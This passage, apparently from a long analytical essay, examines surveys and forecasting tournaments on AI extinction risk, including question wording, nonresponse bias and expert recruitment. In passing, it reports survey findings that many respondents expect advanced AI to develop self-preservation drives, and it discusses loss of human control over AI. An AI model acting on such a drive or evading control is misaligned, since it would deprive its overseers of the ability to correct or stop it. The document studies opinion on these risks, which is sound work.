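| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With about 100 people, the margin of error on a correlation is around 0.2, so only the stronger correlations in the table are distinguishable from zero. The strongest, −0.30, accounts for 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no relationship with the belief that researchers should be concerned, which is the survey's most direct measure of concern.

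Professional safety researchers could account for part of the pattern. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Suppose 20 respondents were familiar with it, three of whom agreed, and seven of the 20 were safety researchers who all disagreed. (Safety researchers' average on this statement was 1.29, close to the strongest possible disagreement.) Without the safety researchers, three out of 13 would have agreed, or 23%. The gap would shrink from 26 points to 18, and with so few people, an 18-point gap could easily be due to chance.

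Instrumental convergence allows a sharper test because it is an argument that advanced AI will try to preserve itself. If learning arguments changes people's minds, familiarity with this one should correlate most strongly with the belief that AI will develop self-preservation drives. The correlation was only 0.17, slightly below that for scalable oversight, which is not specifically about self-preservation. Also, 51% of participants expected these drives to emerge but only 21% knew the concept well, so many evidently reached the conclusion without being very familiar with the argument. The estimates are too imprecise to settle whether learning arguments changes minds, but they fit at least as well with the idea that worried people read more and learn the terms that way.

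Knowledge of ordinary machine learning was linked to less worry on at least one question. Participants who were more familiar with Markov random fields, a fairly specialized statistical tool, agreed more that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). This link is about as strong as the opposite links for safety concepts, so those don't prove that informed people worry.

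Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about malicious use of AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading.

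Russell's text got the best ratings, and answers moved slightly toward concern, but none of the changes was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence against the idea that learning raises concern. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If answers after the reading had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error on a simple comparison between two texts would be about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. (Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow that somewhat.) Reading for under five minutes is also a poor substitute for months of studying the literature. A better test would randomly assign a full course on AI safety to researchers who hadn't asked for one, and question them again a year later.

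### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

An earlier project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), tried to get experts to resolve their disagreements. It brought together superforecasters and people with expertise in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts, then spent months debating them, with incentives for accuracy and persuasion.

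The median AI expert estimated a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster estimated 2.13%. Grace and colleagues list the results for extinction by type of expertise.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
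| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

Experts on nuclear and biological risk, who had no special knowledge of AI, gave nearly the same estimate as the AI experts, while superforecasters gave a lower one. A career spent on large-scale dangers therefore seems to explain the higher estimates more than knowledge of AI does. People with such careers may understand how things go badly wrong, or people who expect disasters may be drawn to the work. The samples were small (only 15 general existential risk experts, for example), and the interval for AI experts is so wide that it overlaps with the superforecasters'.

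AI experts and superforecasters seem to have disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would kill everyone. Their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of almost six. Dividing each group's median chance of extinction by its median chance of catastrophe gives 25% for AI experts and 18% for superforecasters. This is only a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction, because medians can't strictly be divided this way.

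The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that superforecasters considered a deadly or extremely costly AI-driven event more likely than experts did. Their low probability estimates in 2022 were for outcomes with no precedent.

Excluding the few people who answered exactly zero, answers across all tournament participants ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. A disagreement that large is hard to explain as different readings of the same evidence. Some participants probably thought extinction from AI was too far-fetched to need a serious estimate, while others thought it was one of the main possibilities of the century.

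Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. One reason may be that forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so incentives on the long-range questions had to be indirect. Another may be that the two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Someone who starts from how rarely species-wide disasters happen needs strong evidence to put the risk above 1%, while someone who starts from the thought that humanity has never shared the planet with a more capable intelligence needs strong evidence to put it below 1%. Neither side could produce a past case that the other accepted as relevant.

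### The safety specialists' end of the range

Estimates at the high end come from a February 2026 survey of people who lead work on AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033.

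In odds, that 25% is about 6.3 times the 5% from ESPAI's researchers, and the AI experts' 3% in the XPT is about 8.1 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both gaps are much wider than the factor of 1.9 between voters and AI experts. The first comparison mixes a 2026 survey with one from 2023, and disempowerment doesn't count as extinction in the XPT, so the exact factors mean little. Still, which experts are asked can change the answer more than whether experts or the public are asked.

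The leaders' high estimate partly reflects who chooses to enter the field, as with any group of safety specialists. People without expertise can also reach estimates that high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talks began. These people had chosen to attend, and they were more pessimistic than the specialists.

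Safety specialists could be right about AI risk even if they thought it important before they chose the field. Doctors who specialize in a disease also tend to have thought it important beforehand, and patients are right to listen to them. Doctors, though, see the results of their predictions every week. Safety specialists have had many chances to test their predictions about how AI systems behave, but none so far to test whether such systems end in catastrophe.

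### Which expertise is relevant

Researchers who build AI know the technology best, and Grace and colleagues argue that this puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. But they also warn that their participants are not experts in forecasting, and point to signs of unreliability, such as answers to many questions that varied so much that only a minority could be close to the truth. An average can still be accurate if people's errors cancel out, but this is less likely when they share the same training and read the same papers.

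Experts' record of predicting AI's abilities is also mixed at best. ESPAI's participants expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. They expected the mathematics in the 2040s or later. OpenAI's system solved one of those problems less than three years after the survey. The researchers were wrong about both how soon abilities would arrive and in what order. The order matters for risk because a system that can do research before it can do most ordinary jobs gives people less warning.

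Superforecasters have proven skill, but they have found AI hard to forecast. Todd's review found that they and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026, both superforecasters and experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact compared with nine months earlier. This shows that superforecasters respond to evidence, but it also means that their low estimates in 2022 rested partly on expectations that many of them would no longer defend.

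Worried forecasters have done better at predicting recent progress. Epoch AI, a research group, examined predictions for 2025 from people it describes as junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Three-quarters of them thought such intelligence had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, about twice the share in ESPAI who gave at least 10%. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. The results cover only one year and five tests, but they are evidence against the idea that people with high estimates of risk overestimate everything about AI.

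How much should this record shift anyone's view of extinction? Suppose a person's estimate is the product of two numbers: *p*, the chance that extremely powerful AI arrives this century, and *a*, the chance that it causes extinction if it does. The superforecasters' median then gives

*p* × *a* = 0.38%

If superforecasters' only mistake was to underestimate progress, correcting it means raising *p*, which can't go above 100%. A superforecaster who had put *p* at 50% could at most double the 0.38% risk estimate, to 0.76%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, the original *p* must have been about 13% or lower (0.38 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13). Unless superforecasters were that doubtful in 2022 about powerful AI arriving by the end of the century, most of the gap has to come from *a*.

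Faster progress could raise *a* too, as LEAP's experts argued, but no test of AI's abilities measures *a* directly. A forecaster who was right about every benchmark since 2022 would have shown good judgment about *p*, but that record would be little evidence of good judgment about *a*.

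## How question wording changes the comparison

Question wording can make two groups that agree appear to disagree, or hide a real disagreement. Changing a few words doubled AI researchers' median estimate of extinction risk. A different answer format made college graduates' median estimate 750,000 times smaller. Effects like these can obscure the differences between groups, especially when the groups answered different questions. Even when both groups answer the same question, the comparison can mislead if the wording affects one group more than the other.

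### Three versions of one question

The 2023 ESPAI survey of AI researchers offers the cleanest evidence because each participant randomly received one of three questions about extinction. All three asked what probability the participant put on something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit.

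| Cause named | Time limit | Participants | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is odd. Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction (terrorists using AI to make a weapon is another). The second question therefore describes a narrower event than the first, and a narrower event can't be more likely. Researchers nevertheless gave it a higher probability. The means differ by 3.2 points, and the standard deviations of 23 and 26 points give a margin of error of

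1.96 × √( 23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661 ) ≈ 2.3

so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues had also found medians of 5% and 10% when they asked the same two questions in 2022.

Naming a specific cause of disaster may make it easier to imagine. Or some researchers may have read the second question as assuming that control had already failed, and estimated the chance that extinction would follow. If so, their answers weren't inconsistent, because they were answering a different question.

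Adding a 100-year limit also narrows the event, but it lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Either researchers expected nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

The median doubled even though the answers changed only slightly. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second. Hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so a shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Some of the gaps between groups of researchers could have the same cause. Researchers from Asia and those from North America or Europe, for example, had medians of 10% and 5%, but their opinions may be closer than that.

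Changing the wording therefore shifted the median by about as much as the largest group difference that Grace and colleagues reported on these questions. Comparing one group's answers to the first question with another group's answers to the second could show a twofold gap even if the groups agree. Comparisons within ESPAI are safer because random assignment gives large groups roughly the same mix of questions. The wording effect is too small to explain the 25% median among leaders in AI safety, which is two and a half times the highest figure in the table.

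A fourth version of the question asked participants to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Its "extremely bad" outcome seems to cover at least as much as the other questions. Both features should have raised the estimates, but the mean was 9%, well below all three means in the table. Participants probably gave lower answers because they had to leave room for four other outcomes. Someone who says 30% when asked about extinction alone may find that this leaves too little for the good outcomes they also expect. The median was 5%, the same as for two of the direct questions, so a comparison of medians would miss the effect.

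### Set years and set probabilities

Wording had even larger effects on ESPAI's questions about timing. Half of the participants estimated the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by specified years. The others named the years by which that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year gap between researchers from Asia and those from other regions. It is also larger than the 13 years by which the overall forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. (That movement can't be a result of this effect, because both surveys used both formats.)

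The gap was larger still between "tasks" and "occupations". Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded people how hard some jobs are to automate. Also, only the question about tasks told participants to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific progress.

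### What people are told to assume

Adding an assumption to a question can change one group's estimates but not another's. In a survey of the XPT's superforecasters, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When they were asked to assume that AI as capable as humans, or AI that transforms the world, would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1%. The median among ESPAI's researchers was 5% when they had to assume high-level machine intelligence, and it was also 5% in two of the three direct questions, which didn't require that assumption.

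A likely reason is that most AI researchers already expected such machines this century, so the assumption added nothing to their view, while many superforecasters in 2022 did not expect them. The researchers' median is about 22 times the superforecasters' without the assumption and five times with it. These ratios are rough because the surveys differ in other ways, including how they define a disaster. But a question that assumes powerful AI will tend to narrow the gap between people who expect it and people who don't, and the remaining gap better reflects how dangerous they think it would be.

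### Percentages and odds

The largest known wording effect comes from a side experiment to the XPT, the tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The organizers tried two ways of asking college graduates from the general public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100.

When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or about 0.0000067%. Grace and colleagues cite this as an extreme example of how a small change in the question can shift an estimate so much that it means little.

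Which group looks more worried also depends on the question format. Superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.38% for AI and roughly a tenth of that for nuclear weapons. The graduates seem far more worried than superforecasters under the first method, but tens of thousands of times less worried under the second.

Neither figure convincingly measures what the graduates believed. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one by 2100 is a little under 1 in a million. Even if only one in ten such impacts would cause human extinction, asteroids alone would pose a larger risk than 1 in 15 million. People who gave odds that low for all causes together were probably following the examples. But the 5% figure may only mean "a small number", because a percentage question encourages whole-number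 answers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%.

The experiment changed two things at once, the form of the answer and the examples, so it doesn't show which of them mattered more.

The answer format could produce a false education effect. Suppose everybody thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. People who are comfortable with small probabilities write 0.01%, while everyone else writes 1%, the smallest percentage that occurs to them. If 70% of graduates and 40% of other people are comfortable with small probabilities, the graduates' median will be 0.01% and the others' 1%. Graduates' estimate of the risk would appear to be a hundredth of everyone else's, though both groups believe the same thing. If everybody answered in odds instead, the gap could vanish. It could also reverse if people who are less used to such numbers rely more on the examples.

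No study seems to have directly tested whether question wording affects people without degrees more than people with them. Everyone in the experiment had a degree, so it can't be used to compare the two groups, but it does show that a degree does little to prevent wording from changing people's answers.

It is disputed whether question wording affects experts less than other people. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to matter less in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are fluent in probability. Grace and colleagues make a similar argument based on AI researchers' quantitative training. They add that people who had thought more about AI risk, and so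 had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates.

These expectations are reasonable, but they aren't measurements. Examples can influence experts too. The material for XPT participants listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%, which might reflect the list or the evidence behind it. Superforecasters had the same material, but their median was 0.38%, so the list can't have anchored everyone equally.

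Response format matters most for events that people think very unlikely. Whole percentages are precise enough for LEAP's deadly or extremely costly event, where the medians were 35% and 62%, but estimates of extinction are much more sensitive to format. If the AI experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues were more willing than voters to move a slider almost to zero, the slider could explain part of the gap between the two groups on existential risks.

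Most of the 2026 polls that compare people by education avoid this problem because they offer answers such as "somewhat concerned" instead of numbers.

### Naming a worry without a prompt

Extinction is much less prominent in surveys that ask people to name a worry in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

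| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3.4% figure to counter the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. It does show that few researchers put extinction first, but every share is small because there are 51 categories. Even the most common worry accounts for barely a tenth of answers.

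The ranking also depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. Existential risk comes 16th on the full list. Merging it with alignment and control and with disempowerment would give a total of at most 8.4%, since one answer can count in several categories. At 8.4%, the merged category would rank fourth, just behind misinformation. Merging related categories would also move other worries up the list. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly 25% of answers. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

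Answers also varied with researchers' expectations about AI. Those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than those who thought it wasn't (5% versus 1%), and named hype less often (2% versus 10%).

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that surveys like ESPAI treat researchers as if working on AI gave them special knowledge of the future. They also argue that such questions hide how varied and uncertain opinion in the field is, and that a survey about extinction leaves no room for people who see the dangers differently. They note that the organization behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. Karanam says the researchers' answers were valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not for predicting the future.

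The first objection has some force, and Grace and colleagues warn that wording affects the results. The complaint about hidden diversity is weaker, because ESPAI's data show the disagreement clearly, though headlines that quote only the median hide it. ESPAI did ask about other dangers.

Those other questions also show why the two surveys don't contradict each other. "What one thing most worries you" measures salience, and people can easily be more worried by something that is already happening than by a 5% risk. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and was certain that AI would spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation and none extinction. ESPAI's participants answered somewhat like this. When 1,345 of them rated 11 possible problems, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem.

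This reply doesn't settle the question, though. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed the 5% and ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction first. Few researchers did, and neither survey can show why. Either their worries don't follow expected deaths, which is true of most people, or the 5% is a number they give when asked and rarely think about otherwise. In the second case, O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a probability estimate can give a misleading picture of what researchers have on their minds.

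### Offering AI on a list

Similar differences appear when pollsters ask the public what might cause human extinction. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. In 2023, YouGov had instead given people a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three.

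| Cause | Named unprompted | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and similar events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who named AI nearly doubled when it was on a list of options, even though people seem to have chosen only about two items from the list and nearly always wrote down three when they had to come up with their own. AI's share of all answers rose from about 3% to about 8%. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it, or may think of it but fear that it looks silly. People who see AI on a pollster's list know that it is an acceptable answer.

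Rethink Priorities found no clear relationship between education and naming AI, but the limit of three answers could have hidden one. More educated people were more likely to name nuclear weapons, which left them fewer answers for other risks. If they were also slightly more inclined to worry about AI, the two effects could cancel out. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that the limit also affected the result for Reform party supporters, who named AI more often than other voters. They were less likely to name climate change, which may have left them an answer to use on AI.

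An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans directly for the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100. The median answer was around 15%, although the most common was about 1%. The countries and samples differ, but it would be hard to guess that median from a survey in which only 9% of people mention AI.

The 9% figure for the British public and the 3.4% figure for AI researchers come from different questions. The public could name up to three causes of extinction, while the researchers could name only one concern about AI, of any kind. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that the public worries about AI catastrophe nearly three times as much as researchers do.

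Giving researchers and the public the same list of harms makes their answers easier to compare, but it also limits how far those answers can differ. When O'Donovan and colleagues used a list from a British government survey, the two groups agreed on the top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Agreement on a short list of everyday harms doesn't show whether the groups would agree about dangers that aren't on the list.

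### The alternatives on offer

The alternatives a question offers can create a gap between education groups by themselves. In its June 2026 poll, AIPI asked the same voters three questions, each offering a choice between approaches to AI regulation. These questions are about policy, not the likelihood of a catastrophe, but any question that offers a choice can have the same effect.

The "ban" would have made it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. "Regulatory guardrails" would have required companies to take safety measures against extreme risks. "No regulation" would have left all responsibility for illegal activity with the users of AI.

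| Choice offered | Answer | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban | 63% | 63% |
| | No regulation | 18% | 17% |
| | Not sure | 19% | 20% |
| Ban or guardrails | Ban | 13% | 25% |
| | Guardrails | 76% | 60% |
| | Not sure | 11% | 15% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails | 83% | 74% |
| | No regulation | 7% | 9% |
| | Not sure | 10% | 17% |

Education makes no difference to support for a ban on the first choice, but on the second, people without a degree are almost twice as likely to support one. This 12-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about seven points. Unsure answers don't explain the gap, since excluding them widens it to about 15 points.

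Both results are accurate, so a campaigner for a ban could quote the first and an opponent the second. At least 50% of degree holders (63 − 13) and at least 38% of other voters chose a ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. Many people in both groups wanted some kind of control and chose whichever kind the question offered, but degree holders were more likely to prefer the milder kind when it was available.

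AIPI's description of guardrails mentioned AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control, so a voter who feared both could sensibly choose guardrails. The gap therefore isn't evidence that degree holders are less afraid of AI. They may have more faith in regulation, or may think a ban wouldn't work.

### A forecast of votes or a probability

A dispute over LEAP shows that the same kind of mistake can happen after the answers are collected. One of the panel's first questions described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, saying the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

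Critics objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In LEAP's case, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *q*. If it happens, a share *h* of the panel will recognize it as rapid, and if it doesn't, a share *l* will call it rapid anyway. The share of votes the panelist should expect on average is

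*qh* + (1 − *q*)*l*

The expected share equals *q* only when everyone will agree about what happened (*h* = 1 and *l* = 0). If *h* is 60% and *l* is 20%, an expected share of 23% implies that *q* is only 7.5%. A panelist who is certain that AI will end up somewhere between moderate and rapid could also answer 23%. Some people may also have given their single best guess of the vote instead of an average. Someone who thought rapid progress was 51% likely, and would be obvious to everyone if it came, might then have answered 100%.

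The question makes it especially hard to compare groups. To answer it well, a member of the public has to predict both what AI will do and how a panel of mostly experts will describe it. A gap between the public and experts could therefore come from different expectations of AI or from different knowledge of the panel. People who disagree with most of the panel also have a reason to predict the majority's view instead of giving their own, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

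One of the report's coauthors defended the design on the grounds that no instrument can measure whether progress has been "rapid", but a panel vote lets the researchers score and reward forecasts. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't justify calling the answer a probability.

The critics also objected that even the "slow" description was demanding, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents could not choose "less than this". The coauthor replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points can be true, because people read the same description differently. Someone who follows AI closely can compare it with what systems already do, while someone who doesn't may take the label "slow" as information about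 what to expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the main criticism and changed its report by early December 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

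## Who answers, and how the groups are built

Most AI researchers invited to take a survey about AI don't respond. If worried researchers respond more often than others, the survey will overstate how worried the field is, even if its questions are perfect. A large bias of this kind is unlikely in ESPAI, but even a fairly small one could mean that the well-known 5% median would be lower without it. Comparisons between experts and the public also depend on who counts as an expert and on the experts' other characteristics, such as gender.

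### What a low response rate leaves open

Suppose a share *r* of the people invited to a survey answer it. If *p*<sub>R</sub> is the share of responders who hold some view and *p*<sub>N</sub> is the share of nonresponders who hold it, then

true share = *r* × *p*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *p*<sub>N</sub>

Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 ESPAI survey to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%. Among responders, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up about 9% of everyone invited (0.15 × 58%), so the share of all invitees who held this view could be anywhere from 9%, if no nonresponders held it, to 94%, if all of them did.

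That range is too wide to be much use, but even its lower end shows that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, which AI Impacts says people have often denied. More than 1,500 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and no assumption about nonresponders can lower that number.

The median is more fragile. It stays at 5% or above only if at least half of all researchers would give 5% or more. Setting the true share to 50% and solving for nonresponders gives

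*p*<sub>N</sub> = (50 − 0.15 × 58) / 0.85 ≈ 49%

If 49% of nonresponders would have given at least a 5% chance of disaster, compared with 58% of responders, the true median would only just reach 5%. A nine-point difference is plausible, but it would change the result very little, since about half of researchers would still give at least a 5% chance. Serious worry would be rare only if the difference were much larger. For the share giving at least a 10% chance to fall from 38% to 20%, only 17% of nonresponders could have given that answer.

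Some critics of ESPAI argue that any response rate below about 70% is concerning. Hardly any survey of AI opinion could meet that standard. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of the public, 91% of invited panel members took part, but the rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. The response rate was about 13% in Pew's expert survey, 4% in the University College London survey of AI researchers, and about 1.5% among the conference authors whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited.

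The response rate alone doesn't determine the bias. Rearranging the formula gives

error = *p*<sub>R</sub> − true share = (1 − *r*) × (*p*<sub>R</sub> − *p*<sub>N</sub>)

If responders and nonresponders hold the same views on average, nonresponse causes no error at any response rate. Weighting can partly correct Pew's public sample. But nobody has the population figures needed to weight a sample of AI researchers, so surveys of them need other evidence about the people who didn't answer.

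### The case that ESPAI's responders are typical

ESPAI's invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, which should make the survey less likely to attract people because they are worried. The team offered each participant $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. The payment and reminders should bring in people with no special interest in the topic.

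According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team randomly chose two pilot groups of 1,003 researchers and offered payment to only one. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered payment to everyone. An experiment like this can also test for bias. If a larger payment persuades more people to answer but the average estimate of risk stays the same, reluctance to answer probably has little to do with opinions about risk. AI Impacts therefore suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 in future.

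The invitation wasn't completely neutral, because it named some of the organizers and their affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys. Researchers who knew of AI Impacts could have guessed that risk would come up. In 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response rates, although AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment. The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, when far fewer people had heard of the group.

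About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could have seen up to three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons. But if all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of people who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49%.

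Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 responders and 589 nonresponders.

| Group | How often it responded | What is known about its views |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among responders as among nonresponders | Same median chance of extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among responders as among nonresponders | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
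| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | About as worried as others |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Higher estimates of extinction risk among those who studied there |

Correcting for these differences would hardly lower the estimates, because women are only about a tenth of the researchers invited and adding more researchers from Asia would probably raise the estimates slightly.

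This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the traits the team checked had no significant link to researchers' views on when advanced AI would arrive or how it would turn out. A sample can closely match the field on those traits and still be badly skewed in its opinions. That skew can't be checked directly because nonresponders' opinions aren't on record.

### Enthusiasts and refusers

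Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Critical coverage followed, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics of ESPAI often say that people who care about AI risk are more willing to spend time on a survey about AI's future. AI Impacts agrees that this probably happens. It says in its October 2025 FAQ that safety researchers often know about the survey and are keen to take it, and that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited.

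Its reply is that there are too few of these people to matter. Only 10.3% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer that nearly every safety researcher would presumably give. Suppose that all of these participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and that the survey should have excluded every one of them. Among the rest, the share would be

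(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 53%

and the median would still be at least 5%. The FAQ's other argument, that the median was the same among people who had barely thought about the subject, points the same way. So enthusiasts alone can't have produced the headline result.

Neither argument accounts for people who refuse because they think such surveys are harmful or silly. Researchers who have thought about AI risk and dismissed it may be more likely to delete the email than those who have never thought about it. In 2024, AI Impacts gave nonresponders a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI, and the other to attention going to long-term risks instead of systemic problems.

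AI Impacts says that perhaps 10% of nonresponders could have similar motives, though it thinks this unlikely. If they all put the risk below 5% and other nonresponders resemble responders, the share putting it at 5% or more falls from 58% to 53%. Using the two-in-twelve figure instead of 10% lowers the share to just under 50%. Keeping the 10% figure but also removing all the enthusiasts gives about 48%.

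The figure therefore stays near half even under fairly harsh assumptions. "About half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" is a safer summary than "the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%", because it stays roughly true if responders are somewhat more worried than the field as a whole. The figures would be badly wrong only if nonresponders were very different from responders. There is no direct evidence either way, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate.

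### Recruitment for the 2022 tournament

Critics of the XPT question how it recruited participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The critics argue that the difference in attendance could account for some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

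An invented example shows how. Suppose 80% of people who have attended a meetup put the chance of extinction from AI above 1%, and 40% of everyone else does, regardless of whether they are experts or superforecasters. The share above 1% would then be

- experts: 0.42 × 80 + 0.58 × 40 ≈ 57%
- superforecasters: 0.09 × 80 + 0.91 × 40 ≈ 44%

The experts' median would be above 1% and the superforecasters' below it, although expertise made no difference to anyone's forecast.

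This probably doesn't explain all of the real gap, because the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and more than half of the experts had never been to a meetup. Comparing only the experts and superforecasters who had never attended one would be a much better test, though still an imperfect one, because some people who share the movement's views never go to its events.

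Attendance also doesn't show that somebody's forecast is wrong. An AI expert might have gone to a meetup after studying the risks and finding them serious. But we can't infer from the sample what experts in general would conclude, because the organizers found so many of its experts in or near a community already known for worrying about these risks.

Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk, possibly because they mostly discuss the subject with people who agree with them. If so, even well-informed insiders are a poor guide to what their profession thinks, and researchers who ask them to suggest participants may get a more worried sample than they realize.

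### Who counts as an expert

There is no license or register for AI experts, so every research team has to draw its own line.

| Source of "experts" | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
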